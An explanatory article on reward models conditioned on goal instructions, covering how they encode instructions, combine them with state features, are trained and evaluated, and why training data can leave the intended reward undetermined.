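# Reward models conditioned on goal instructions, and whether they learn what the instructions mean

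## What it means to condition a learned reward on an instruction

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward. A trajectory is the sequence of states, and sometimes actions, in one attempt at a task. Its return is the sum of the rewards, G = Σ γᵗ rₜ, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, usually makes later rewards count for less.

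The reward in a board game is easy to write down because the rules define a win. Most practical tasks have no such rule. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that even fitting a peg into a hole usually needs a reward learned from data when camera images are the only input. Rewards are even harder to write when the task is given as a spoken or written instruction. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "build an L-like shape from red blocks". A program that rewards this must accept the shape anywhere and in any orientation, regardless of any blue blocks around it. A program that does the same for every permissible instruction amounts to a full interpreter of the language.

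A reward model is a network trained on evidence of what people want. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) sorts that evidence into expert demonstrations, specified goals, and human preferences between trajectories. An ordinary reward model r(s) scores a state or trajectory s for one task. A conditioned reward model r(s, g) takes the instruction g as a second input, so the same behaviour can score high under one instruction and low under another. The instruction may be a sentence, a formal expression or a vector. Because networks compute with numbers, a sentence is first converted into a vector, called the instruction features.

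The simplest conditioned reward is 1 if the state s satisfies the goal g and 0 otherwise. Yu and colleagues also give a graded form, R(s, g) = −d(φ(s), ψ(g)), where φ and ψ map the state and the goal to vectors in a common space and d is the distance between them. The vector ψ(g) contains the instruction features. When g is fixed, the reward depends only on the state, and its values across all states form the reward landscape for that instruction.

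The true reward, r*(s, g), is the score that the person giving the instruction intends. Researchers know it exactly only in constructed experiments, where they wrote it themselves. In other settings, they have to approximate it with human labels.

### One model for many instructions

The alternative to conditioning on the instruction is to train a separate reward model for each one. Suppose a household robot should obey "move X to Y" for ten objects and ten places. That would take a hundred models, each learning from scratch what its object looks like. A shared model trains on all ten commands that involve the cup, and can use what it learns about cups from one command in the other nine. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) observe in *RoboReward* that earlier work on learned robot rewards typically built one model for one robot setup. They instead train general-purpose models on 45,000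 scored episodes from many kinds of robot.

A shared model can also score an instruction that was absent from training, without further training, though whether the score is right has to be tested. With separate models, one for each instruction, there is no score for a new instruction until another model is trained.

A learned reward conditioned on an instruction also separates what an agent should do from how to do it. *From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) uses the example command "go to the fruit bowl". A valid reward for it could be little more than a fruit-bowl detector applied to the agent's camera view. The same detector would work in any house, whereas a policy needs a different route in each one. Bahdanau and colleagues similarly reason that knowledge of how instructions define goals should generalise more strongly than knowledge of the behaviour that reaches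 them. The drawback is that someone has to train a policy on the reward in every new setting. Fu and colleagues concede that where time or safety rules this out, a policy that maps language directly to actions may be better.

However, a model shared across instructions can fail to use the instruction correctly, a problem that doesn't arise in a model built only for "go to the cup". The shared model's reward r(s, g) can be nearly constant in g, or it can vary with g for the wrong reasons, and the average score on familiar data may not reveal either problem.

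Researchers turned commands into rewards before they used neural networks to do it. MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues mapped English to rewards in *Translating English to Reward Functions* (2014) and *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions* (2015), while other systems mapped it to action sequences. The 2015 system could apply its commands in new environments and on a robot with different actions, but a designer had written the possible rewards by hand, in symbols. A related paper by MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues, *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment*, shows one such template, which gives a reward of 1 if a given block is in a given room and 0 otherwise. A statistical translation model turned "take the yellow chair to the red room" into that template, plus the constraints that the object be yellow and the room red. Williams, Gopalan and colleagues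 (2018), in *Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions with Weak Supervision*, still translated commands into a formal notation, the lambda calculus. In the same year Bahdanau and colleagues, and independently Fu and colleagues, learned the reward from images without a formal notation. Language has since become the usual way to state the goal, and most of the robot reward models that Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* use it.

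### A corridor with a cup and a plate

A conditioned reward model can seem correct when it is wrong, as a small example shows. A corridor has five cells in a row, with a cup in cell 2 and a plate in cell 5. The instruction is either "go to the cup" or "go to the plate", and the true reward is 1 in the cell that holds the named object and 0 elsewhere. In this corridor, as in all the training data, the floor happens to be red under the cup, blue under the plate and grey elsewhere.

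Three learned models differ in what they reward. The named-object model rewards standing at the object named in the instruction. The any-object model rewards standing at any object, whatever the instruction. The floor-colour model rewards red floor when the instruction contains "cup" and blue floor when it contains "plate".

| Reward | Instruction | Cell 1 | Cell 2 (cup, red) | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 (plate, blue) |
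|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | go to the cup | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True reward | go to the plate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Named-object model | go to the cup | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Named-object model | go to the plate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Any-object model | go to the cup | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Any-object model | go to the plate | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Floor-colour model | go to the cup | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
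| Floor-colour model | go to the plate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row is one reward landscape. Suppose an evaluator has recordings of agents that were told "go to the cup". All three models score the final state 1 if the agent walked to cell 2 and 0 if it stopped in cell 3, so more recordings of these two kinds would not help tell the models apart. A wrong-object failure, in which the agent does the requested action to an object that the instruction did not name, exposes the any-object model. An agent that goes to the plate instead of the cup earns 1 from that model and 0 from the other two.

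The floor-colour model is harder to detect. Its rows match those of the true reward in every cell, so no recording from this corridor can distinguish it from the named-object model. Swapping the two floor colours would reveal the difference, because the floor-colour model would then send an agent told to "go to the cup" to the plate instead. Floor colour is a spurious correlate, a feature that predicts reward in the training data but is not part of what the instruction means. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) attributes the frequent failure of learned robot rewards in new environments to spurious correlations of this kind.

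### Five tests

The most direct test is agreement with the true reward on the same states. Agreement cannot mean identical numbers, though, because different rewards can call for the same behaviour. Gleave and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent when

R′(s, a, s′) = λR(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with λ > 0,

where a is the action that leads from s to s′ and Φ is any bounded function of the state. The factor λ changes only the scale. The terms in Φ can add a bonus for each step towards the cup and take it back for a step away, and the best policy stays the same. For a conditioned reward model, λ and Φ may even differ between instructions without harm to the policy for any one of them. The weakness of this test lies in the choice of states: in the original corridor the floor-colour model passes it perfectly.

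The score should also change when the instruction changes. An instruction swap tests this by scoring the same recording again with only the instruction altered. The any-object model fails because its two rows are identical. Zhang and colleagues call this property task grounding. They treat it as separate from temporal consistency, because a reward that rises smoothly through a recording may still be wrong if it does not depend on the task. The floor-colour model passes the swap, so a further test is needed to check that the score stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the colour of the floor. What counts as irrelevant depends on the instruction, since floor colour does matter when the instruction is "go to the red tile".

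A model that passes all of these tests may still have memorised only two rules, one for each training sentence. Researchers therefore also test it on held-out instructions, which they keep out of training. How much this test shows depends on what is new. If training covered "go to the cup", "go to the plate" and "push the cup", then "push the plate" recombines familiar parts. "Go to the bowl" contains an unfamiliar word, and a model can score it correctly only with knowledge from some other source, such as earlier training on pictures and text. The building can also be new, and Fu and colleagues test new combinations of objects and places separately from new houses.

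Finally, a policy trained on the learned reward should behave well by the standard of the true reward. This comes closest to what a reward model is for, but it is a poor test on its own. For example, an agent trained on the any-object model might start in cell 1 and be able to move one cell per step or stay put. Under "go to the cup", it walks to the cup in cell 2 and stays there, as intended. Under "go to the plate", it also stops at the cup, because it gets reward there sooner. If it starts in cell 4 under the same instruction, it goes to the plate. An evaluator who started every agent next to the right object would therefore see no fault in the any-object model.

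An agent can behave correctly even when its learned reward is wrong. Gleave and colleagues give an example with three states. A user prefers A to B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A when it can, but if A is out of reach it goes to C, the worst option. Judging a reward by the trained agent's behaviour can also make a perfect reward look bad, if the training algorithm fails to optimise it.

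### Pairwise accuracy, AUROC and regret

Pairwise accuracy is the share of trajectory pairs that the learned reward puts in the same order as the true reward or a human judge does. Pairs that the true reward or the judge rates as equal are left out. Guessing gives 0.5. Both trajectories in a pair may be failures, with one coming closer to the goal.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) needs only a label of success or failure for each recording. *LxCIM* (2025) gives it as P[s(X⁺) > s(X⁻)], the chance that a random success X⁺ scores above a random failure X⁻, which is 0.5 for a random classifier. The curve plots the share of successes scoring above a threshold against the share of failures above it, as the threshold moves down through the scores. Each time the threshold passes a failure, the curve moves one step to the right, and the height of the strip under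 that step is the share of successes that outscore that failure. The strips add up to the average of that share over all failures, which is the same chance. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) proves this result with integrals.

The corridor shows that a model can get a high AUROC while ignoring the instruction. If each cell is the end of one recording, "go to the cup" has one success, in cell 2, and four failures. The any-object model gives the same output whatever the instruction, but it ranks the success above cells 1, 3 and 4 and ties it with cell 5. Counting the tie as half, its AUROC is 3.5/4 = 0.875. The score rises to 1 if the wrong-object failure is left out and drops to 0.5 if only wrong-object failures are used. *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes that the extreme values of AUROC do not depend on the ratio of positives to negatives,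 but the score can depend heavily on the kind of failure. After the repainting, the floor-colour model scores 0.375, worse than guessing.

*PredictaBoard* also notes that AUROC stays the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the scores, so it does not measure whether the scores are the right size. Pooling scores across instructions can lower AUROC even when the order within each instruction is perfect. Suppose a model gives successes 0.9 and failures 0.6 under "go to the cup", but 0.4 and 0.1 under "go to the plate". AUROC is 1 for each instruction. If both instructions have the same number of successes and the same number of failures, pooling their scores lowers AUROC to 0.75, because every success at the plate ranks below every failure at the cup. A pooled figure therefore mixes errors of order with differences of scale between instructions, and those differences of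 scale need not mislead a policy trained under one instruction at a time.

Regret measures what a mistake costs. It is the true reward lost by choosing what the learned reward ranks highest:

regret(g) = G*(π*, g) − G*(π̂, g),

where π* is the best policy under the true reward, π̂ is the best policy under the learned one, and G* is the expected return of each under the true reward. Reduce the corridor to a single choice of cell, with a coin toss for ties. The named-object model has zero regret. The any-object model has an expected regret of 0.5 under either instruction, half of everything on offer, despite its AUROC of 0.875. The floor-colour model goes from 0 to 1 when the paint changes.

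Gleave and colleagues define a distance between reward functions, EPIC, that correlates them after removing differences of scale and of Φ. They prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret in absolute units, provided the transitions used in the comparison cover those the policies visit. *STARC* (2023) argues that, for most purposes, regret should be measured relative to the total reward available. Losing one unit of reward, for example, matters much less when a thousand were available than when only one was. The paper proves that EPIC does not guarantee a limit on this relative regret.

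## How one network produces a different reward for each instruction

Conditioned reward models compute a score in three steps. An encoder turns the instruction into a vector of instruction features, the network combines this vector with features of the state, and the last layers reduce the result to one number. This design lets the score depend on the instruction, but the network has to learn that dependence in training. With some kinds of training data, it can learn to ignore the instruction altogether.

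### From a sentence to a vector

The simplest encoding is a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the instruction's position and 0 everywhere else. With three instructions, "go to the cup" could be (1, 0, 0), "go to the plate" (0, 1, 0) and "push the cup" (0, 0, 1). These vectors are all equally far apart, so the encoding doesn't show that two of the instructions mention a cup. It also has no position for a new instruction. Fu and colleagues define their problem with this kind of identifier for each task, then replace it with the words of the instruction.

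Their encoder represents each word as a one-hot vector and feeds the words in order to an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which updates a running vector at every word. The final vector is used as the instruction features. Commands that mention a cup now share part of their input. In *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) also use an LSTM, with 100 outputs, and train it together with the reward. An encoder trained from scratch like this has no information about words that never appear in its training commands.

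A language model already trained on large amounts of text can fill that gap. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) and *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) both take their features from the pretrained model T5. They freeze T5, keeping its weights fixed while the reward model trains, so a word that is new to the reward model still gets an informative vector. However, the reward model has to rely on the distinctions T5 makes between sentences.

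The main model of Bahdanau and colleagues has no single instruction vector. Its commands are formal expressions, such as

NorthFrom(Color('red', Shape('circle', SCENE)), Color('blue', Shape('square', SCENE))),

which asks for a red circle directly above a blue square. For each command the program assembles a network out of small modules, one per word, in the same arrangement:

m_NorthFrom( m_red(m_circle(h)), m_blue(m_square(h)) ).

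Here h stands for features of the image. The circle and square modules take h as input, and each module passes its output to the module that encloses it, until NorthFrom produces the final features. The tree's structure attaches "red" to the circle and "blue" to the square, whereas an LSTM has to learn from examples that word order determines which color goes with which shape. A tree requires a known grammar, so Bahdanau and colleagues also built an LSTM version for commands without one.

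### Why adding the two inputs is not enough

Suppose a network scores the state and the instruction separately and adds the results, r(s, g) = f(s) + h(g). For any two states s₁ and s₂,

r(s₁, g) − r(s₂, g) = f(s₁) − f(s₂).

The instruction has dropped out, so a state that ranks higher under one instruction ranks higher under all of them. In the corridor with the cup in cell 2 and the plate in cell 5, "go to the cup" requires f(cell 2) > f(cell 5) and "go to the plate" requires the reverse, so no choice of f and h satisfies both. Turning the sum into a probability with the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) doesn't help, because that function preserves order.

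An additive model can still reduce its training error. If 80% of the recorded attempts at "go to the cup" succeed but only 30% of those at "go to the plate" do, h(g) can fit this difference, although doing so doesn't help an agent decide where to go. A related effect appears in question answering about pictures. *FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017) lists results on CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes with questions, where one network answered 46.8% of the questions correctly without receiving the pictures.

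The standard way to give a network two inputs is to concatenate them, which means joining the vectors end to end, and then to apply a linear layer. The weight matrix splits into a part for each input:

W[s; g] + b = W_s s + W_g g + b.

*Feature-wise transformations* (2018) points out that concatenating the conditioning input to the input of a linear layer is the same as adding a shift that depends on the conditioning input. If this layer outputs the reward directly, the reward is the sum of a state term and an instruction term, so the instruction cannot change the ranking of states.

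A nonlinear layer removes the restriction. Let c be 1 at the cup and 0 elsewhere, and let p be 1 at the plate and 0 elsewhere. Let g_c be 1 when the instruction names the cup, and g_p be 1 when it names the plate. With ReLU(x) = max(0, x), a common nonlinearity, the reward

r = ReLU(c + g_c − 1) + ReLU(p + g_p − 1)

is correct in every cell. At the cup under "go to the cup", the first term is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and the second is 0. At the cup under "go to the plate", both terms are 0. The instruction still only adds a shift, but the shift now decides whether a unit can rise above its threshold. This is why concatenation works in deeper networks. When Fu and colleagues compared it with multiplication in their own model, they found no appreciable difference in performance.

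Learning such a function from sums alone can take a large network, though. Jayakumar, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them*, study a layer that contains products from the start:

f(x, z) = zᵀWx + zᵀU + Vx + b,

where x would hold the state features, z the instruction features, and W a weight for every pair of the two and every output. If z is one-hot, the first term simply picks out a separate set of weights for each instruction, much like keeping separate models in one file. Instructions whose features overlap share weights. On small synthetic functions, the number of parameters that an ordinary network with one hidden layer needed for gating or for dot products seemed to grow exponentially with the size of the input. For the multiplicative layer, growth was quadratic. Plain sums were easier for the ordinary network. These experiments concern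 how easily a network learns an interaction, since with enough units an ordinary network can approximate any of these functions.

### Multiplying, scaling and matching

A weight for every pair of features is expensive, and most conditioned reward models use a cheaper form of product. Fu and colleagues compute

r = FC(e_image ⊙ e_language),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors of equal length number by number and FC is a small fully connected network. If the third image feature responds to cups, a large third number in the language vector lets it through and a zero blocks it. Colas and colleagues restrict the multipliers to values between 0 and 1 and apply them to each object in the scene separately. Their reward is 1 if at least one object satisfies the goal, so "grasp any blue thing" works the same way wherever the blue thing appears in the list of objects.

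Feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), from Perez and colleagues, both scales and shifts:

FiLM(x) = γ(g) ⊙ x + β(g).

A generator network computes the scales γ and the shifts β from the instruction. With γ fixed at 1, FiLM reduces to concatenation. A γ of 0 switches a feature off and a negative γ reverses it, as an instruction like "stay away from the laptop" might require. Perez and colleagues tested what the scales and shifts each contribute to question answering. A network trained with γ fixed at 1 lost 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, and one trained without β lost 0.5. They then took the full trained network and replaced γ with its average over the training set, so that it no longer depended on the question. Accuracy fell by 65.4 points, compared with 1.0 point when they did the same to β. A network trained with only shifts was almost as accurate as the full network, but the full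 network depended on its scales.

Bahdanau and colleagues apply FiLM inside the layers that process the image. *Masked IRL* applies it directly to the state, a list of 19 numbers for the positions and rotations of the robot's hand, a table, a laptop and a person. FiLM scales each number separately, so it cannot compute the distance between the hand and the laptop, which depends on both positions. The four-layer network that follows has to compute that distance.

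Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues compute the reward directly as an inner product of a behaviour vector and an instruction vector, r(τ, g) = φ(τ)ᵀψ(g), where φ(τ) is a learned vector for the trajectory τ and ψ(g) is the vector a frozen T5 encoder gives the instruction g. Suppose trajectory A has the vector (0.9, 0.1) and trajectory B has (0.2, 0.8). Under an instruction with vector (1, 0), A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.2. Under (0, 1), A scores 0.1 and B scores 0.8, so the ranking reverses. Under (0.5, 0.5), both score 0.5. Once φ has been learned, the rewards for a held-out instruction depend entirely on the vector the encoder gives it.

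The length d of the vectors limits how many different landscapes the model can express. With d = 1, an instruction can only keep a single ranking, reverse it or flatten it. For any d, at most d landscapes can be independent, and every other one is a weighted sum of those. Ten instructions that each give 1 to a different cell and 0 to the other nine therefore need at least ten dimensions. Fewer are enough if the model only has to give the right goal the highest reward. For example, ten goal vectors of length 1 can be spread evenly around a circle in two dimensions, with each instruction given the same vector as its goal. Every goal then scores 1 under its own instruction, and its neighbours score cos 36° ≈ 0.81. With a hundred goals, the neighbours score 0.998, and a small error in φ would be enough to give the wrong goal the highest reward.

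A frozen encoder also limits how much the reward can differ between instructions. A trajectory's scores under instructions g and g′ differ by φ(τ)ᵀ(ψ(g) − ψ(g′)). If the encoder gives the two instructions almost the same vector, the scores can differ substantially only if φ(τ) is very large.

Most recent robot reward models start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images or video together with text, and use its attention layers to combine the instruction with the images. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) feeds the instruction and then the video frames into one such model, Qwen3-VL-4B, with an extra learned marker after each frame. In an attention layer, each position in this sequence takes in a weighted sum of information from other positions, with weights computed from dot products between their vectors. An image patch that shows a cup can therefore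 draw on the word "cup". Each position can use only what comes before it, so the instruction is placed first to make it available at every frame. A small network then turns the vector at each marker into a reward. This design can represent very detailed interactions between words and images, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will learn any.

### Four training objectives

The most direct objective is to classify goal states. Let D(s, g) be the model's estimate of the probability that state s satisfies instruction g. Training minimises

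L = −E₊[log D(s, g)] − E₋[log(1 − D(s, g))],

where E₊ averages over correct pairs of state and instruction and E₋ over incorrect ones. The data are finished states with their instructions, plus a supply of negatives, and nobody has to show how to reach a goal. Bahdanau and colleagues take their negatives from the states that the policy visits while it attempts the instruction. Some of those states do satisfy the instruction once the policy improves, so the labels need a correction.

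Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning works from demonstrations. It assumes that people choose trajectories with a probability that rises exponentially with total reward R:

p(τ | g) = exp R(τ, g) / Σ_τ′ exp R(τ′, g), L = −Σ log p(τ | g),

where the second sum runs over the demonstrations. Training raises the reward where demonstrators go more often than the policy that the current reward would produce, and lowers it where they go less often. The sum over all possible trajectories τ′ is the hard part. Fu and colleagues avoid approximating it by working in mapped houses, where they know the effect of every action. *Masked IRL* estimates it from sampled trajectories.

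With preference comparisons, a person or a program only has to say which of two trajectories is better under an instruction. The Bradley-Terry model turns a difference in reward into a probability,

P(A ≻ B | g) = exp r(A, g) / (exp r(A, g) + exp r(B, g)) = σ(r(A, g) − r(B, g)),

and training minimises L = −log P for the trajectory that was preferred. Both trajectories can be failures, which makes this objective useful for attempts that nobody can easily put a number on.

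Progress prediction gets its labels from the clock. In a successful recording of T frames, the target at frame t is t/T, and the loss in its simplest form is

L = (1/T) Σₜ (r(o₁…oₜ, g) − t/T)²,

where o₁…oₜ are the frames so far. Liang and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins and use a classification loss instead. They add a loss for detecting success and a comparison loss, for which the model takes in two recordings together and predicts directly which one carries out the instruction better. The comparison loss lets them use failed attempts, for which t/T would be wrong. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RynnValue*, predict the seconds left until completion, which also come from timestamps. They warn that a model can exploit regular intervals between frames, or the order of the frames, without attending to what the frames show. To prevent this, they sample at irregular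 times and shuffle the frames.

These objectives differ in whether a term h(g) that depends only on the instruction affects the loss. If h(g) is added to the total reward of every trajectory, it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference and in the maximum-entropy ratio, so learning it does not lower the loss. It does not cancel in classification and progress prediction, where a model can lower its loss by learning which instructions tend to go with high labels.

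### Negative examples and the wrong instruction

If all the training examples are successes, a goal classifier can reach zero error by labeling everything a success. Progress prediction is harder because the score has to rise over the recording. But each recording comes with only one instruction, and the arm's movement alone may be enough to predict how much time has passed. Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) argue in *The Right Kind of Wrong* that training on successes alone cannot produce a reward model that reliably scores failures and partial completions.

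They compare four sources of failed attempts: an operator guiding the robot's arm through a mistake, the robot's own policy failing, a person making the mistake by hand, and a simulation. Such recordings teach a model what poor execution looks like. However, a dropped object or a missed grasp counts as a failure under most instructions, so a score f(s) for general competence may separate these failures from successes without using g.

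Pairing states with the wrong instructions penalizes a network that ignores the instruction. Suppose the training data contain each goal state with its own instruction, labelled 1, and equally often with a different instruction, labelled 0. A classifier that ignores the instruction must give the same answer q in both cases. Its average loss, −½ log q − ½ log(1 − q), is lowest at q = 0.5, where it equals log 2 ≈ 0.69. The network can only lower the loss further by using the instruction. If only one pair in ten is mismatched, a constant answer of 0.9 brings the loss down to 0.33, so the network gains less by using the instruction. A model that ignores the instruction also can't get below log 2 on preference data in which A beats B under one instruction and B beats A equally often under another.

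Researchers produce such pairs in several ways. In the simulated world of Colas and colleagues, a programmed partner describes what the agent has achieved when each attempt ends, and every other goal the agent knows becomes a negative example for that final state. Liang and colleagues draw two recordings with different instructions and keep only one of the instructions. The recording that doesn't match it gets a progress target of zero throughout. Lee and colleagues keep the video fixed and have language models write new commands for it. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, "clean the pot on the stove" earns no credit, while a command to put the pepper on a shelf earns partial credit because the robot handled the pepper.

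Lee and colleagues also measured how much their added negatives matter. Their 4-billion-parameter model, which predicts scores from 1 to 5, had an average error of 0.845 on their benchmark, compared with 1.450 without any added negatives. Restoring only the rewritten commands reduced the error to 1.075, and videos cut off before completion accounted for the rest of the improvement. However, the same procedure produced much of the benchmark, although people checked those examples. On the part with real robot failures and human scores, the added negatives made almost no difference (the error was 0.806 with them and 0.797 without).

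Wrong instructions can also be too easy to spot. If a substitute instruction comes from a recording in another kitchen, the object it names may not be in the picture, and a model can reject the pair just by checking for the object. That check would not catch a wrong-object failure, where both objects are in view. Commands rewritten for the same scene, like those of Lee and colleagues, better test whether the right thing happened to the right object, but a model might recognise the style of machine-written commands and mark them down without using the video. Exchanging instructions between recordings avoids this, since the same sentence is right for one recording and wrong for another. However, the rule that Liang and colleagues use only requires the two instructions to differ. If one recording's instruction was "pick up the cup" and another's was "lift the mug", a correct performance could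 get a target of zero.

Some methods penalise wrong behaviour without any labelled negatives. In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the sum over τ′ includes the walk to the plate when the instruction is "go to the cup", so a demonstration of the walk to the cup also lowers the relative reward of the walk to the plate. When Bahdanau and colleagues train the policy alongside the classifier, a policy that collects reward at the wrong object provides the relevant negative example for the classifier. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses only successful demonstrations. Its model predicts how the scene should change next if the instructed task is going well, and rewards the robot according to how closely the actual change matches in direction and size. The network needs the instruction to make that prediction when one scene appears in training with several instructions,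 but the earlier frames may be enough if every recording from a kitchen has the same instruction.

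## What training data can and cannot determine about the intended reward

A network can use every word of the instruction, train on unlimited data and still learn a reward other than the intended one, because different rewards can fit the same data equally well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe a source of data as a function that turns a reward into observations, such as demonstrations or comparisons. If two rewards produce the same observations, no amount of data from that source can distinguish them. This ambiguity matters only when the two rewards lead to different behaviour, which they often do.

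### Rewards that differ but call for the same behaviour

Potential shaping means adding the term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) from the equivalence formula given earlier. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that this never changes which policies are best. The reason is that nearly everything cancels in the sum over a trajectory s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

Σₜ γᵗ(γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

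In a task without end, the first term on the right shrinks to zero, and the other depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not choose. In the corridor with the cup in cell 2, suppose Φ is 1 in that cell and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.9. An agent that steps onto cell 2 and off again earns a bonus of 0.9 and then a penalty of 1, which discounting reduces to 0.9, so it gains nothing from the detour. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other transformation, except multiplying the reward by a positive constant, can make a worse policy look best unless one assumes more about the environment.

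As noted earlier, the potential and the scale may both differ between instructions:

r′(s, a, s′, g) = λ(g) r(s, a, s′, g) + γΦ_g(s′) − Φ_g(s), with λ(g) > 0.

A model might reward each step towards the cup under one instruction, and only arrival at the plate under the other, with rewards fifty times larger. The best policy for each instruction would still be the right one. The difference in scale can matter in practice if a single policy network learns all the instructions together, because the instruction with the larger rewards tends to dominate the network's updates.

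Adding the same constant to the reward at every step is a special case of shaping only if the task never ends. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the cup, which ends the attempt. With an extra 0.5 per step and γ = 0.9, reaching the cup in one step is worth 1.5, while staying away forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Skalse and colleagues exclude this case from shaping by requiring Φ to be zero in states where the task is over.

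### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues work out what remains undetermined about the reward even with unlimited data. Every data source in the table below also leaves the reward undetermined on transitions that an agent cannot reach in the training environment.

| Data for one instruction | What else remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Shaping with Φ = 0 at every starting state |
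| Comparisons of whole trajectories, with Bradley-Terry noise | Shaping with the same Φ at every starting state |
| Comparisons of whole trajectories, without noise | The same, and at least a positive scale |
| Demonstrations by an agent that chooses better actions more often | Any shaping, and how reward is divided among the possible outcomes of an action |
| Demonstrations by a perfect agent | Any change that keeps the same actions best in the states it visits |

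Noisy comparisons determine more about the reward than noiseless ones, because the frequency of mistakes shows how much two trajectories' returns differ, while noiseless answers show only which return is higher. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that people choose the better trajectory 88% of the time if the returns differ by 2, and 98% of the time if they differ by 4. This depends on people making mistakes in the way the model assumes. If people are less consistent about "tidy the desk" than about "go to the cup", the learned scale for tidying will be too small.

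In practice, most pairs get only one label, so nobody observes these frequencies. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that training on such labels could push the score differences towards infinity, because a single label treats the preference as certain and a larger difference always fits it better. The network gives similar scores to similar items, which helps keep the differences finite. Part of what looks like a learned scale λ(g) therefore comes from the network rather than the labels.

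Comparisons within one instruction also cannot determine a constant c(g) added to the reward, because it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference, as h(g) did earlier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves this for language models, where the prompt takes the place of the instruction. In *A-IPO* (2025), the reward depends on the user's intent as well as the prompt, so the undetermined constant can depend on both.

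The comparisons form a graph in which each point is a trajectory paired with an instruction, and each link is a comparison between two points. *ResponseRank* restates the known result that the Bradley-Terry model determines the scores of a finite set of items, up to one constant added to all of them, if the links connect the whole set strongly enough. When trajectories are compared only under the same instruction, each instruction forms a separate cluster with its own constant. For example, a model could score success and failure at 3 and 1 under "go to the cup" and at −4 and −6 under "go to the plate". It would order both pairs correctly, but a single success threshold of 0 would accept the failure under the cup instruction and reject the success under the plate instruction.

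The constants also matter when scores from several reward models are combined. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) notes that the minimum or median score is meaningless if each model has a different constant for the same prompt. The paper adds a small penalty, η(r(A, g) + r(B, g))², which pushes the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. This makes scores comparable across models, but not across instructions. If most pairs under an easy instruction are two successes and most pairs under a hard one are two failures, the penalty centres both sets of scores on zero.

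Comparisons across instructions would connect the clusters. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason to compare only answers to the same prompt. It also shows that, if scores follow a normal distribution, answers to different prompts differ more in score on average than answers to the same prompt, which makes the labels more reliable. But for a robot, someone would have to judge whether it walked to the cup better than it walked to the plate, and it is not obvious what that means.

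### Red or left

The more serious ambiguity concerns situations missing from the training data. For example, a robot is told to "pick up the red one" from a table with a red object and a blue object, and in every training scene the red object is on the left. A reward that gives 1 for picking up a red object then fits the data exactly as well as one that gives 1 for picking up whatever is on the left.

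| Object picked up | On the left | On the right |
|---|---|---|
| Red | In training: both rewards give 1 | Not in training: "red" gives 1, "left" gives 0 |
| Blue | Not in training: "red" gives 0, "left" gives 1 | In training: both rewards give 0 |

As with floor colour in the corridor, more recordings of the same arrangement would not help distinguish the two rewards. Shaping or rescaling cannot turn one into the other, because they lead to opposite choices when the objects swap places.

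In this case, what the network learns depends on the network and its inputs. Consider a linear model r = a·x + b·y, where x is 1 for red and 0 for blue, and y is 1 for left and 0 for right. Any weights with a + b = 1 fit the data. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero, changes both weights equally and ends at a = b = ½, so the two objects tie in a swapped scene. If the code for "left" is 2 instead of 1, the same procedure ends at a = 0.2 and b = 0.4. The blue object in a swapped scene then scores 0.8 and the red one 0.2, so an arbitrary choice of units has determined what "red" means in the model. Real networks are more complicated, and researchers test which of two features they learn by deliberately correlating the features in the training data.

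One labelled recording from a swapped scene is enough to tell these two candidates apart. If the robot picks up the red object on the right and the label is 1, the "left" reward is wrong. For preference data, the best pair to compare is red on the right against blue on the left. The "red" reward predicts that people choose the red object 73% of the time, compared with 27% for the "left" reward, so the comparison should be repeated a few times if people make mistakes.

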